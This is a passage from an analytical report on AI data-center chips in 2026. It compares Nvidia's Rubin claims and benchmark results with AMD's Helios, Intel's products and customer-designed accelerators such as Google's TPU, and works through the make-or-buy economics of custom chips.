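Serving one user at a time would be very expensive, so operators group users together. The GPU can then read the model's parameters once to generate a token for everyone in the group. Larger groups lower the cost of each token but make each user wait longer for the next one.

Suppose that for each round of tokens a GPU reads 20 gigabytes of shared parameters, plus 0.8 gigabytes of cache for each user (the cache size is invented). At 100 tokens a second per user, Blackwell can read 80 gigabytes from memory per round. The parameters take 20, and the remaining 60 are enough for 75 users. The table repeats the calculation for faster replies and for Rubin's revised memory speed.

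| Tokens per second for each user | Users on Blackwell | Users on Rubin | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 75 | 215 | 2.9 times |
| 200 | 25 | 95 | 3.8 times |
| 320 | 6 | 50 | about 8 times |
| 400 | 0 | 35 | Blackwell serves nobody |

Rubin's memory is 2.4 times as fast in every row. Its advantage grows because, at high speeds, reading the parameters takes nearly all of Blackwell's time, while Rubin still has time left. The example leaves out limits on how fast the chips can do arithmetic, which matter most for large groups, and the fact that different users need different experts. But it shows how Nvidia can find a tenfold gain without any part of the chip being ten times as fast.

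### What Nvidia assumes for a tenth of the cost

Nvidia calculated the tenfold saving by comparing GB200 and Rubin racks running one model, Kimi-K2-Thinking, with 32,000 input tokens and 8,000 output tokens. It describes the work as "highly interactive", which puts it towards the lower rows of the table. Results also depend on the software, and are best when operators use four-bit numbers, spread the experts across the whole rack, and use separate GPUs for reading prompts and writing answers. Nvidia adds that the performance figures are "subject to change".

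Calculating cost per token also requires a price, which Nvidia doesn't give in its footnote. The machine in the earlier example costs $100 an hour and makes 100 million tokens in that time, or $1 per million. If its successor costs $150 an hour, it must make 15 times as many tokens to bring the cost down to 10 cents per million. Nvidia also claims a tenfold gain in tokens per megawatt for the same model. This is consistent with the claimed tenfold cut in cost per token only if a megawatt of Rubin costs about as much to own and run as a megawatt of Blackwell, which a buyer with a price quotation can check.

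Nvidia's claim that training on Rubin takes a quarter of the GPUs is based on a 10-trillion-parameter model trained on 100 trillion tokens in one month. Nvidia labels this result "projected". The largest model in June's MLPerf training round had 671 billion parameters.

### Tests on real machines

In July Nvidia publicised a comparison at equal power, which TMTPost's *英伟达发布Vera Rubin平台进展* reported on the 22nd. CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia's chips, had run the model DeepSeek R1 on both Rubin and GB200 with all the major software improvements switched on. At the same speed per user, Rubin produced ten times as many tokens per megawatt as GB200. Ten is the best case, not the average, because the gap on CoreWeave's chart peaks near ten in the middle of the range of speeds. *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Enters The Stage With A Monstrous 10x Uplift* (Mujtaba, 2026) gave the results as 800,000 and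 80,000 tokens a second "at The Same 150MW". The numbers make sense per megawatt, but the 150MW figure must be a mistake, since a single Rubin rack has exceeded a million tokens a second on the same model.

A month later, Koparkar reported a much larger gain for Nvidia, with up to 30 times the output per megawatt and a thirty-fifth of the token cost, this time compared with the newer GB300. Nvidia had run the test itself on AgentX, a set of recorded coding sessions from the research firm SemiAnalysis, which had yet to review the result. In October, the developers of vLLM (2026), a free program for serving language models, published an AgentX result with Nvidia as co-author. They found that Rubin produced 7.8 times as much output per GPU as the older GB200. The results don't contradict each other, because the tests used different software and measured different things, but a gain that varies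 this much is a poor basis for a budget.

MLPerf is the closest thing to a neutral test. MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities, sets the tasks and reviews the results, but the manufacturers and their customers run the tests. Rubin first appeared as a preview entry in the September 2026 inference round. The table uses the results in Nvidia's *Data Center Deep Learning Product Performance Hub*, scaled to 72 GPUs where the GB300 entry used more.

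| Model and time limit | Rubin | GB300 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, no limit | 1,183,000 tokens/s | 676,000 tokens/s | 1.7 times |
| DeepSeek R1, 80 ms per token | 1,176,000 tokens/s | 507,000 tokens/s | 2.3 times |
| DeepSeek R1, 15 ms per token | 653,000 tokens/s | 260,000 tokens/s | 2.5 times |
| Qwen3-VL, no limit | 2,393 items/s | 1,305 items/s | 1.8 times |
| Qwen3-VL, 12 s per answer | 2,323 items/s | 1,210 items/s | 1.9 times |
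| Qwen3-VL, 1.5 s per answer | 1,307 items/s | 349 items/s | 3.7 times |

Rubin's lead grows with shorter time limits, as the memory example would suggest. Nvidia's *MLPerf Benchmarks* advertises the 3.7 figure. These gains are per GPU, and they would be smaller per megawatt because a Rubin GPU uses more power than a GB300.

The tenfold figure reappeared in November in Endpoints, a new MLPerf test for agents. Nvidia (2026) reported more than ten times GB300's output per kilowatt on the model Kimi K3, with each user getting at least 50 tokens a second. According to the footnote, 32 Rubin GPUs met that minimum while handling 1,024 requests at once, and produced 41,414 tokens a second on 101 kilowatts. Forty-eight GB300 GPUs met it with only 48 requests, and produced 2,210 tokens a second on 60 kilowatts. That is 410 tokens a second per kilowatt for Rubin and 37 for GB300, a ratio of 11.

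With one request per GPU, the GB300 system was close to the point where it could serve nobody at the required speed, and a ratio between the two systems favors Rubin most near that point. Rubin's users also waited longer for an answer to begin. The slowest tenth waited at least 4.7 seconds, compared with 2.3 on GB300. MLCommons had verified the GB300 result but not yet Rubin's when Nvidia published the comparison. Still, AI agents run long sessions at speeds like these, so the test reflects work that customers pay for.

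Training results are closer to the specifications. Nvidia (2026) reported in November that Rubin trained models up to twice as fast as Blackwell Ultra in MLPerf. In June, GB300 had been up to 1.6 times as fast as GB200. If both maximums applied to the same model, Rubin would be 3.2 times as fast as GB200, a little short of the promised 3.5 times. *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026) reports that only Nvidia's platform had results on every training benchmark, so for some models buyers could not compare it with every rival.

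### Cheaper chips and cheaper tokens

Nvidia argues on its performance hub that cost per token matters most and that the price of computing, or petaflops per dollar, gives an incomplete picture. For example, if a Rubin system cost $150 an hour and made 1.5 billion tokens in that time, each million tokens would cost 10 cents. A rival system at half the hourly cost would have to make 750 million tokens an hour to match that. If it made only 300 million, each million would cost 25 cents. Where the electricity supply is fixed, the slower system's owner would also have fewer tokens to sell.

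This is a sound way to compare machines, and it suits a company that sells fast machines at high prices. A low purchase price, the main attraction of many custom accelerators, isn't enough to make a machine the better buy. But a buyer still needs to know the rival's output on the same model at the same speed, and Nvidia's comparisons with Blackwell don't include that.

The argument is weakest for work that nobody is waiting for. A company that summarises documents overnight can use very large groups, where Rubin's gain over GB300 in MLPerf was 1.7 or 1.8 times. A rival system that only matched GB300 would then produce cheaper tokens than Rubin if its hourly cost were less than about 55% of Rubin's.

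## Competing chips from AMD and Intel

Only AMD showed a product that competes with Rubin, though reports on the CES announcement often named both AMD and Intel as Nvidia's competitors. AMD designs processors and graphics chips and, like Nvidia, pays other companies to manufacture them. Its Instinct accelerators are the main alternative to Nvidia's for buyers who want a general-purpose AI chip and don't plan to design their own.

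### What AMD showed at CES

In its 5 January release, AMD (2026) described the whole MI400 series, a family of accelerators for different kinds of customers. Helios, AMD's first rack-scale system, combines the MI455X with the company's new "Venice" server processors and its own network cards. The MI440X is for companies that want to run AI on their own premises. Tom's Hardware's *AMD touts Instinct MI430X, MI440X, and MI455X AI accelerators* describes an ordinary server with eight MI440X chips and one CPU, which a company can install without changing its data center's power or cooling. This server competes with Nvidia's board of eight Rubin GPUs, not with the NVL72.

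A third chip, the MI430X, is for scientific computing, where simulations often need 64-bit numbers. AMD rates it at up to 288 trillion 64-bit operations a second, while Nvidia lists 33 trillion for a Rubin GPU. Nvidia gave much of Rubin's silicon to four-bit arithmetic, which suits chatbots better than climate models, though Nvidia also has software that builds 64-bit results from less precise ones. Orders for the MI430X include chips for Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States and for the French supercomputer Alice Recoque.

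AMD also previewed the MI500 series, due in 2027, and promised up to 1,000 times the AI performance of its MI300X from 2023. According to the footnote, AMD was comparing a projected MI500 rack with an MI300X "platform", its name for a board of eight chips. If the new rack holds 72 GPUs, as Helios does, a factor of nine in the claimed increase comes from the rack having more GPUs.

### Helios and the Vera Rubin NVL72

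The table shows the two companies' published figures for each rack. An exaflop is a thousand petaflops, and a petabyte is a thousand terabytes.

| | AMD Helios | Nvidia Vera Rubin NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs per rack | 72 | 72 |
| HBM4 memory | 31 TB | 20.7 TB |
| Memory bandwidth, as stated at CES | 1.4 PB/s | 1.6 PB/s |
| Memory bandwidth, latest figure | 1.7 PB/s | 1.4 PB/s |
| Four-bit speed, dense | 2.9 exaflops | 2.5 exaflops |
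| Four-bit speed, sparse | none given | 3.6 exaflops |
| Eight-bit speed | 1.4 exaflops | 1.3 exaflops |
| Promised date, as of January 2026 | second half of 2026 | second half of 2026 |

The memory figures are the easiest to compare because both companies count the same type of memory. Each MI455X has 432 gigabytes and each Rubin GPU has 288. The difference matters most when an operator uses only a few GPUs per model. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 560 gigabytes at 4.5 bits per parameter. Four Rubin GPUs would have about 590 gigabytes left for users' conversations, while four MI455Xs would have nearly 1,170, about twice as much. Across a whole rack, the model takes up very little of the total memory, so AMD's advantage falls to about 50%.

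The four-bit speeds are harder to compare. When AMD (2026) launched Helios in July, it claimed 15% more four-bit performance than Nvidia. TechRadar's *AMD's Helios beats Nvidia on memory at rack level and on compute* pointed out that Helios's 2.9 exaflops is less than Nvidia's 3.6, and raised the possibility that AMD was counting Nvidia's chips differently. The footnotes show that AMD used Nvidia's dense figure of 35 petaflops per GPU, compared with 40 for its own, while Nvidia's 3.6 exaflops is a sparse figure. AMD's comparison is fairer for models that need dense arithmetic, but an operator whose models don't may find Nvidia's rack faster.

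The two companies also use different four-bit formats. AMD's figure is for MXFP4, an open standard in which every 32 numbers share a multiplier that must be a power of two. Nvidia's NVFP4 uses a more finely adjustable multiplier for every 16 numbers, so it usually loses less accuracy in rounding. Both ratings are theoretical maximums. According to TechRadar, AMD acknowledged at its launch that measured four-bit speed was about half the peak.

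In July AMD also claimed that its Helios rack would produce up to 30% more tokens per dollar than the Vera Rubin NVL72. Nvidia had not given buyers a comparison with a rival, and AMD used the same model and input and output lengths as Nvidia had for its tenfold claim. But AMD estimated the result from modelled speeds and its own projection of hourly prices. The price assumption alone could account for the 30% advantage, because if the two racks produced tokens equally fast, Helios would only have to rent for 23% less.

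Burke (2026), in *AMD Helios Reaches Parity with Vera Rubin NVL72*, called this the first generation in which AMD matched Nvidia's flagship rack on specifications. Burke thought AMD's support for open standards was its more lasting advantage. The links inside Helios run over a form of Ethernet with published specifications, so a large customer can have its own version built with parts from several suppliers.

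### How AMD affected Rubin's memory

The two racks switched rank in memory bandwidth during 2026. Each stack of HBM4 memory sends data to the processor along 2,048 lines. At the industry standard of 8 gigabits a second per line, a stack delivers about 2 terabytes a second. The MI455X has 12 stacks and the Rubin GPU has eight. AMD can therefore reach its current 23.3 terabytes a second at about 7.6 gigabits a second per line, which is within the standard, whereas the 22 terabytes a second that Nvidia announced at CES needed about 10.7.

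Months before CES, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia wants 10Gbps HBM4 to blunt AMD's MI450, report claims* reported claims that Nvidia was asking memory makers for parts faster than the standard. MI450 is AMD's name for the group of chips that includes the MI455X. SemiAnalysis also wrote that Nvidia was trying to catch up with AMD, and expected the first Rubin systems to have memory bandwidth closer to 20 terabytes a second than 22, because the suppliers were struggling. At CES, according to TweakTown, Nvidia raised its stated bandwidth by another 10%, putting Rubin ahead of the 19.6 terabytes a second AMD was then advertising. Nvidia later reduced its figure to 19.2, consistent with SemiAnalysis's forecast.

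Nvidia's change to an expensive part of its chip is better evidence of competition than anything in the keynote. But Nvidia decided on the change well before January, and would have had the same reason to make it if it had saved the details for March.

### The OpenAI agreement

On 6 October 2025, three months before CES, AMD and OpenAI announced that OpenAI would deploy 6 gigawatts of AMD's GPUs over several generations. Deployment of the first gigawatt, using the MI450 series, was to begin in the second half of 2026 (OpenAI, 2025).

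Companies measure such deals by the power the machines draw because electricity is often the hardest thing to get. Nvidia's specifications allow for 40,000 Rubin GPUs in a 100-megawatt site. If AMD's chips need about as much power, a gigawatt would run about 400,000 of them, or more than 5,500 Helios racks.

AMD also gave OpenAI a warrant to buy up to 160 million AMD shares, about 10% of the company, at one cent each, Tom's Hardware reported. OpenAI earns the shares in stages as it installs more chips and AMD's share price rises. To receive them all, it must deploy the full 6 gigawatts and the share price must reach $600, about three times what it was when the companies signed, according to Tom's Hardware.

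At $600 the shares would be worth $96 billion. AMD has said only that each gigawatt is worth tens of billions of dollars. At $20 billion per gigawatt, OpenAI would pay $120 billion for the chips and get 80% of it back in shares. *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?* (Shan, Nishball and Xie, 2026) puts the possible rebate at up to 105%, which would mean that OpenAI was being paid to take the chips. AMD would pay the rebate in shares rather than cash, so its existing shareholders would bear the cost by owning a smaller part of the company, though its share price would have tripled.

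The agreement shows that one of the industry's most demanding buyers thought AMD's chips were good enough to use on a very large scale. It is weaker evidence that other customers, who would get no shares, should prefer them to Nvidia's.

### Two racks due in the same half-year

Helios gave Nvidia its most direct competitive reason to disclose Rubin's details early. A customer planning a data center for late 2026 could order either rack and expect a similar wait. Neither was on sale in January, so the customer had to choose based on the published specifications and how much it trusted each supplier's schedule.

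A small difference in earnings or delivery date could decide such a choice. If both racks arrive in time to work for 30 months, and Helios earns $13 million a month and Rubin $14 million (again, invented figures), Rubin earns $420 million in total and Helios $390 million. But a delay of a little over two months would erase Rubin's advantage. Nvidia therefore had reason to publish a specification that beat AMD's and to give some assurance about production, and it did so at CES.

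Some of these customers also had to decide early, because Helios uses a double-width cabinet and the NVL72 does not, so a hall laid out for one cannot easily be switched to the other. AMD had already compared Helios with Vera Rubin in October 2025, claiming 50% more memory, and Tom's Hardware (2025) reported that Oracle would deploy about 50,000 of the Helios GPUs. If Nvidia had waited for its spring conference, buyers would have spent ten weeks comparing AMD's figures from CES with older ones for Rubin.

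The OpenAI and Oracle deals are also the only change in late 2025 that supports the competitive explanation. AMD had sold accelerators for years, but it had not previously had a rack of this size with similarly large orders.

OpenAI had already committed to both Nvidia's and AMD's chips, and its president, Greg Brockman, joined AMD's Lisa Su on stage at CES (The Decoder, 2026). Nvidia had more to gain with companies that had not yet chosen, some of which would see OpenAI's AMD order as a sign that AMD was now a safe choice.

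### Did Helios ship on time?

AMD soon faced rumours of delay, as Nvidia had. In February 2026 SemiAnalysis reported that AMD would make only samples and small numbers of Helios racks in the second half of the year. It said manufacturing problems would delay mass production until the second quarter of 2027, and that customers' working systems would not generate their first tokens until then. Tom's Hardware reported that Anush Elangovan, AMD's vice-president for software, called the assessment wrong and said Helios was "on target for 2H 2026".

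The Next Platform (2026) also doubted the delay, because AMD had not mentioned one to investors in its results a few weeks before, and failing to disclose such an important delay could have got it into trouble with the US securities regulator. However, HotHardware's *AMD Says Report Of Delayed Instinct MI455X AI Accelerator Launch* (2026) noted that "shipments" can mean anything from early samples to deliveries in volume, so AMD could keep its promise even if SemiAnalysis was right about mass production.

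AMD launched Helios on 23 July and said the system was in full production, as Nvidia had said of its own in January. Shipments would begin by the end of September, according to The Straits Times' *AMD says its newest AI server is in full production* (2026). Shan and colleagues were less impressed with AMD's progress and wrote of a "production ramp hell". The day before the launch, AMD announced that Anthropic would deploy up to 2 gigawatts of MI455X chips. Nvidia had listed Anthropic at CES among the companies it expected to adopt Rubin, so the early unveiling had not secured Anthropic as an exclusive customer.

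In early November, Su told investors that AMD had shipped the MI455X in volume during the third quarter. According to *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand* (Kovar, 2026), Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle had switched on their first Helios racks and were running their latest models on them. AMD thus met its target date, about a month or two after Nvidia shipped its first Rubin racks for revenue. SemiAnalysis seems to have been too pessimistic about when customers would get useful work out of the machines.

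It may still have been right about volume. AMD has not published the number of racks, and "first racks" at five customers could be a very small part of the thousands in OpenAI's first gigawatt. Su expected deployments to rise substantially in the fourth quarter, when Dell, HPE, Lenovo and Supermicro would begin shipping. On 2 December, EconoTimes' *HPE Among First to Ship AMD Helios Racks Globally With Juniper Networking* still described HPE's racks as planned for 2026. AMD and its customers plan to deploy about 3 gigawatts in 2027, so most of the first large orders will arrive then.

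Memory may be one of the limits. TechRadar warned in July that other buyers had reportedly reserved much of the HBM4 supply. In November AMD added the MI450X, which has less memory but the same throughput, according to *AMD widens MI400 family for Helios* (Peddie, 2026). Using less memory per chip might let AMD sell more racks, but it would reduce AMD's clearest advantage over Rubin.

### AMD's sales

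AMD's data-center revenue in the quarter to September 2026 was $8.5 billion, up 97% from a year earlier, according to Blackwood (2026), in *AMD reports third-quarter revenue of $13.4 billion, up 45% Y-Y*. Only part of that came from accelerators, because the figure includes EPYC server processors, which are also selling very well. Nvidia's data-center revenue was $107.6 billion in a quarter that ended a few weeks later, more than 12 times as much. Rubin's first $20 billion was more than twice AMD's total data-center revenue for the quarter.

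The share warrants have begun to affect AMD's accounts. Blackwood reports that the value of AMD's obligations to customers who hold the warrants changed by $1.1 billion. Partly for that reason, net income rose only 6% from the previous quarter, while operating income rose 42%.

AMD expects growth to speed up. It forecasts total revenue of $17 billion for the fourth quarter, according to *AMD, 데이터센터 매출 97%↑…리사 수 "내년 매출 80% 이상 성장* (박, 2026), a Korean report on the results. Su also predicted that revenue would grow by more than 80% in 2027 and that data centers would provide about 80% of it. If AMD's revenue for 2026 comes to roughly $52 billion, that implies about $75 billion from data centers in 2027. Nvidia took in more than that in a single quarter of 2026. AMD would still be much the smaller supplier if it met these forecasts, but an extra $40 billion or so a year is enough to matter to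 Nvidia.

### Intel

Intel's main launch at CES was Panther Lake, a laptop processor sold as the Core Ultra Series 3. It does not compete with Rubin in data centers. Its AI section can perform about 50 trillion operations a second, enough to blur the background of a video call or run a small language model. A Rubin GPU is rated at 50 petaflops, a thousand times as much, though in a less precise number format.

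Panther Lake was also Intel's first consumer chip made with 18A, its most advanced manufacturing process. Intel wanted to use it to show that its factories had caught up with those of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes chips for Nvidia and AMD. If 18A and its successors succeed, Intel could one day manufacture accelerators for other companies, perhaps including Nvidia, even if its own AI chips fail.

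Intel had a data-center accelerator, Gaudi 3, which grew out of its 2019 purchase of the Israeli start-up Habana Labs. It went on sale in 2024 with 128 gigabytes of memory and a rating of about 1.8 petaflops in eight-bit arithmetic. Rubin has more than twice the memory and is nearly ten times as fast. Intel competed on price, asking $125,000 for a board of eight chips.

Few customers bought Intel's Gaudi chips. Intel had hoped to sell $500 million of them in 2024, but that October Pat Gelsinger, then its chief executive, told investors that the company would miss the target. He blamed the change from Gaudi 2 to Gaudi 3 and software that was hard to use. Nvidia's data-center business was then taking in $500 million about every day and a half.

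Intel has since had trouble producing a successor to Gaudi. In January 2025 it decided to use the planned successor, Falcon Shores, only for internal testing while it worked on a rack-scale system with a later chip, Jaguar Shores. In October 2025 it announced Crescent Island, an inference GPU for air-cooled servers with 160 gigabytes of the cheaper, slower kind of memory that Nvidia attaches to its CPUs. Intel planned to give customers samples in the second half of 2026. On that schedule, customers would be testing single chips while Nvidia and AMD were delivering complete racks. Crescent Island might find buyers who care more about cost and easy installation than speed, but it is not an alternative to the NVL72.

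In the notes to its July 2026 launch, AMD compared its accelerators with Nvidia's and mentioned Intel only when comparing server processors. Intel is still a major supplier of those processors, and AI agents are increasing demand for them, but AMD has been gaining in that market too. Dominic Daninger of Nor-Tech, which builds computers with chips from all three companies, told Kovar in November that he hoped Intel would "start doing better".

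Intel is also Nvidia's business partner, so the two are not simply rivals. In September 2025 Nvidia agreed to buy $5 billion of Intel's shares, about 4% of the company, and Intel agreed to design server processors that connect directly to Nvidia's GPUs. Nvidia completed the purchase in the last week of December, days before both companies presented at CES.

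## Chips designed by Nvidia's own customers

Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI all use Nvidia's GPUs in very large numbers and also design their own AI chips. These chips, called custom accelerators or ASICs (application-specific integrated circuits), are less versatile than GPUs but let their owners avoid paying Nvidia's profit margin. Google has been designing its own chips the longest, and in late 2025 it began to find outside customers for them on a scale that led Nvidia to respond publicly.

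### How Google's TPU differs from a GPU

Google has used its Tensor Processing Unit, or TPU, since 2015. Most of the chip's arithmetic happens in a matrix unit, a square grid of simple circuits that each multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total. In recent TPUs the grid is 256 by 256, so it can do 65,536 multiplications every clock cycle.

The chip first loads a block of the model's parameters into the grid, one per circuit, and then feeds in the data from one side. Each number travels along its row, and every circuit on the way multiplies it by the parameter stored there. The running totals travel down the columns and leave the grid as finished results. The chip therefore reads each input once and uses it 256 times. Fetching a number from memory takes far more energy than multiplying it, so much of the saving comes from this reuse.

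A GPU has matrix units too, but they are smaller and share the chip with thousands of general-purpose arithmetic units and the circuits that schedule their work. Google left most of those units and circuits out of the TPU. As a result, a TPU does badly on work that doesn't fill its grid. A 64-by-64 block of parameters, for example, uses only a sixteenth of it. Google's compiler also plans the movement of data before the program runs, which works best if the programmer can fix all the sizes in advance. An unusual new model may run slowly on a TPU until someone rewrites it.

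Google also connects its chips differently. Up to 9,216 of its seventh-generation TPUs, called Ironwood, can work as one system, compared with 72 GPUs in Nvidia's rack. But each Ironwood links directly only to its six nearest neighbours, so data for a distant chip makes several hops, while Nvidia's switches let any GPU in the rack reach any other. Google's layout works well for the regular data exchanges in training but less well for the scattered traffic of a mixture-of-experts model.

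Google shares this work with Broadcom, an American chip company. Google decides what the chip should do and designs the main logic. Broadcom turns the design into a layout that a factory can print, adds its own circuits for sending data off the chip at high speed, and arranges production at TSMC. It also supplies networking parts, according to CRN's *Broadcom Signs Anthropic, Google TPU 'Groundbreaking' Deals To Drive AI Capacity*. In April 2026 Broadcom committed to designing and supplying Google's future TPUs through 2031, as Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom to supply Anthropic with 3.5 gigawatts of Google TPU capacity* reported. Google pays Broadcom a margin on each chip, but by most estimates it is smaller than Nvidia's.

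### October to December 2025

On 13 October, a week after AMD's agreement with OpenAI, OpenAI and Broadcom announced that they would deploy 10 gigawatts of accelerators designed by OpenAI by the end of 2029. On 23 October Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, agreed to use up to a million TPUs in a deal worth tens of billions of dollars, with more than a gigawatt of capacity due in 2026.

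On 18 November, Google released Gemini 3, which it had trained only on TPUs, and the model went straight to the top of many public rankings. Training was supposed to be the part of the market where Nvidia was safest. But Google had ten years of TPU software and could design its models and chips together, so Gemini 3 was weak evidence of what another company could do with TPUs. Anthropic's order was better evidence, because Anthropic's engineers already knew Nvidia's, Amazon's and Google's chips, though Anthropic wasn't fully independent because Google was an investor in it.

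The Information, a technology news site, reported on 24 November that Meta was discussing a purchase of TPUs worth billions of dollars. Meta would rent some from Google's cloud in 2026 and install others in its own data centers from 2027. Google had until then offered TPUs mainly through its own cloud, so a sale like this would make it a direct competitor of Nvidia as well as a customer. Although no deal had been signed, Nvidia responded on social media the next day, writing that it was "delighted by Google's success", that it was "a generation ahead of the industry", and that only its platform ran every AI model.

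Amazon was also using its own chips on a large scale, with about half a million Trainium2 accelerators running in a project for Anthropic by late October. On 2 December it launched Trainium3, in systems of up to 144 chips. Microsoft was further behind. It had announced its first accelerator, Maia 100, in 2023, but the chip's successor was delayed until 2026.

Like AMD's large orders, these deals were recent and could explain why Nvidia broke with its usual calendar. When Nvidia made its earlier Rubin announcements, no outside laboratory had ordered TPUs on this scale, and Google was not negotiating to put them in other companies' data centers. Nvidia's post shows that the company was paying attention, but not that it released the details of Rubin earlier as a result.

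The timing of the unveiling might have mattered most to Meta, which was choosing between suppliers that winter. On 17 February, six weeks after CES and a month before GTC, Nvidia announced that Meta would deploy millions of Blackwell and Rubin GPUs. The keynote may not have influenced this deal, because Meta, like Nvidia's other largest customers, had probably seen the specifications beforehand. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter article on Google's chip sales, counts Meta among the TPU's customers too.

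### When designing a chip pays

A company that needs AI chips can buy them or pay to have its own designed. Designing pays when

*N* × (*P* − *C*) > *F*,

where *N* is the number of chips it needs, *P* is the price of a bought chip, *C* is the cost of making one that does the same work, and *F* is the fixed cost of the design, which is the same for one chip or a million.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a customer pays $30,000 for each Nvidia GPU but could design an equivalent chip for $500 million and build each one for $12,000. It would save $18,000 per chip and break even at about 27,800 chips ($500 million ÷ $18,000). A saving of that size is plausible because Nvidia's gross margin was about 73% in the quarter to October 2025. On a $30,000 chip, that leaves Nvidia about $22,000 for research, other overheads and profit.

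Software raises the fixed cost, because a custom chip needs a compiler and replacements for CUDA's ready-made routines, and both have to be kept working as the models change. If this costs another $300 million, the break-even point rises to about 44,400 chips.

The design may also fail. Reuters reported in 2025 that Meta dropped an in-house inference chip in 2022 after a small trial went badly, then ordered billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia GPUs. If one design in four fails and saves nothing, the expected saving falls from $18,000 to $13,500 per chip.

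A late chip has to compete with whatever Nvidia is selling when it arrives. Suppose the company's chip is a year late, and Nvidia's newer GPU does the same work for the equivalent of $20,000. A working design then saves only $8,000 per chip, and the expected saving is $6,000.

| Costs and risks included | Fixed cost | Expected saving per chip | Break-even number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design only | $500 million | $18,000 | 27,800 |
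| With software | $800 million | $18,000 | 44,400 |
| With a one-in-four chance of failure | $800 million | $13,500 | 59,300 |
| With a year's delay as well | $800 million | $6,000 | 133,300 |

A hyperscaler could easily reach even the last figure, 133,300 chips. They would draw a third of a gigawatt if each used about as much power as a Rubin GPU. A company that needs 10,000 chips would do better to keep buying them under any of these assumptions.

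At very large volumes, the design cost per chip becomes small. Spread over a million chips, $800 million is $800 each. The savings then depend mainly on how good the chip is. If it does only half the work of Nvidia's new GPU, the company needs two, at a combined cost of $24,000, to replace one that costs $20,000. It loses $4,000 for each GPU it replaces, so the total loss grows as it builds more chips.

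The formula also shows how early details of Rubin might have persuaded a company halfway through a design to give up, since in the table a cheaper Nvidia chip more than doubles the number of chips needed to break even. None of the best-known designers gave up, and Microsoft launched Maia 200 three weeks after CES.

### Why the same companies still buy from Nvidia

Cloud companies still need GPUs for customers who ask for them, and in case the models they run themselves change. Chips of every kind were in short supply in 2026, so companies that designed their own usually used them to supplement their Nvidia orders rather than replace them.

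Anthropic's use of other suppliers' chips has not stopped it from using Nvidia's. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company has built software that assigns each job to Trainium, TPUs, or GPUs from Nvidia or AMD. Anthropic says this took years of significant investment. It is one of the largest outside users of TPUs, yet between May and October 2026 it also agreed to rent up to $120.5 billion of Nvidia-based capacity from SpaceX. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026), an article based on the prospectus for Anthropic's share offering, puts the cost at about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is running.

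Nvidia has also found ways to earn money from other companies' chips. Amazon said in December 2025 that its future Trainium4 chip would support NVLink Fusion, a version of Nvidia's fast links between chips that Nvidia licenses for use with other companies' processors.

A customer can benefit from having its own chip without using it much. Suppose a company wants 200,000 GPUs and Nvidia asks for $30,000 each. The company could build a chip that does the same work for $25,000, including all the extra trouble. Nvidia makes more by selling at just under $25,000 than by losing the order, as long as that price is above its own costs. The company then saves about $1 billion, more than the $800 million it spent on design and software in the earlier example, even if it never installs one of its own chips.

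Nvidia has to believe a customer's threat to switch to its own chips, so a chip that exists only in a presentation gives the customer little leverage. The threat is also weaker when chips are scarce, because Nvidia can let that customer leave if another is waiting to pay $30,000. Nvidia had such buyers waiting for most of 2026.

Nvidia's prices for its largest customers are secret, so the evidence for these discounts is indirect. Parekh recalls that Nvidia reacted quickly when OpenAI began renting TPUs in 2025, that a new deal between the two companies followed, and that OpenAI said it had no plans to use TPUs. In November 2025, SemiAnalysis estimated that OpenAI had saved about 30% on its Nvidia machines without deploying any TPUs. Outsiders can't check that estimate, and the order of events doesn't prove that Nvidia paid to keep OpenAI's business.

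Some of the benefit probably comes as finance instead of a lower price. Less than a month after Anthropic's TPU agreement, on the day Google released Gemini 3, Nvidia said it would invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. Anthropic committed to buying $30 billion of computing from Microsoft that would run on Nvidia's chips. Parekh reports that in August 2026 Nvidia also promised credit support, worth over $100 billion, for a data center that OpenAI is planning in Ohio. Huang wrote at the time that OpenAI had committed about $600 billion to Nvidia servers through 2030. An investment or a guarantee lets Nvidia help one customer without lowering the price of its chips, so the next customer can't demand a matching discount. It can also be very valuable to a young company that would struggle to borrow so much by itself.

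### Nvidia's agreement with Groq

In December 2025, Nvidia faced its own choice between making and buying. Several start-ups, including Groq, had built chips that could generate answers for a single user much faster than a GPU. Groq's founder, Jonathan Ross, had worked on Google's first TPU. On 24 December, twelve days before the CES keynote, Groq announced that Nvidia had licensed its technology and would hire Ross and other senior staff. The licence was non-exclusive, and Groq remained a separate company. Nvidia paid $20 billion, according to *英伟达高管称Groq机架已全面量产 AI推理"低延迟"大战升温* (2026), a report by the Chinese news agency 财联社. The report calls the deal Nvidia's largest acquisition, although it was legally a licence.

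Groq's chips are fast because they store the model's parameters on the same piece of silicon as the circuits that do the arithmetic, whereas a GPU has to keep fetching them from separate stacks of memory. Groq's type of memory, SRAM, is far faster but takes up much more space, so a chip holds only 500 megabytes.

Nvidia announced the resulting product, the Groq 3 LPX, at GTC in March. Each rack holds 256 chips with a total of 128 gigabytes of this memory, less than half the memory capacity of one Rubin GPU. In Nvidia's four-bit format, a trillion-parameter model would need five racks for its parameters alone. Nvidia avoids this problem by selling the LPX as an addition to Vera Rubin. CBINEWS's *英伟达专用推理加速器Groq 3 LPX全面投产，为AI智能体提速* (2026) explains that the GPUs read the user's prompt and the surrounding context, while the Groq chips write the answer.

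The firm Artificial Analysis measured an LPX system running Gemma 4 31B at 3,400 tokens a second with a context of 100,000 tokens, four times as fast as rival platforms. The context is long, but the model is small. Its 31 billion parameters take up about 17 gigabytes in the same format and fit easily in one rack. The result is weak evidence of how fast the system would run a model thirty times larger, the size many coding agents use.

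On 24 August, eight months after the agreement, Wheatley (2026) reported in *Nvidia's dedicated inference accelerator Groq 3 LPX enters full production* that the accelerator had reached that stage. A new accelerator normally takes years to design, so Groq must have done much of the work already, and Nvidia was paying partly to save time. Samsung makes the chips, so they do not compete with Rubin for space in TSMC's factories. Nebius was the first cloud company to commit to them and planned to have them online by the end of the year.

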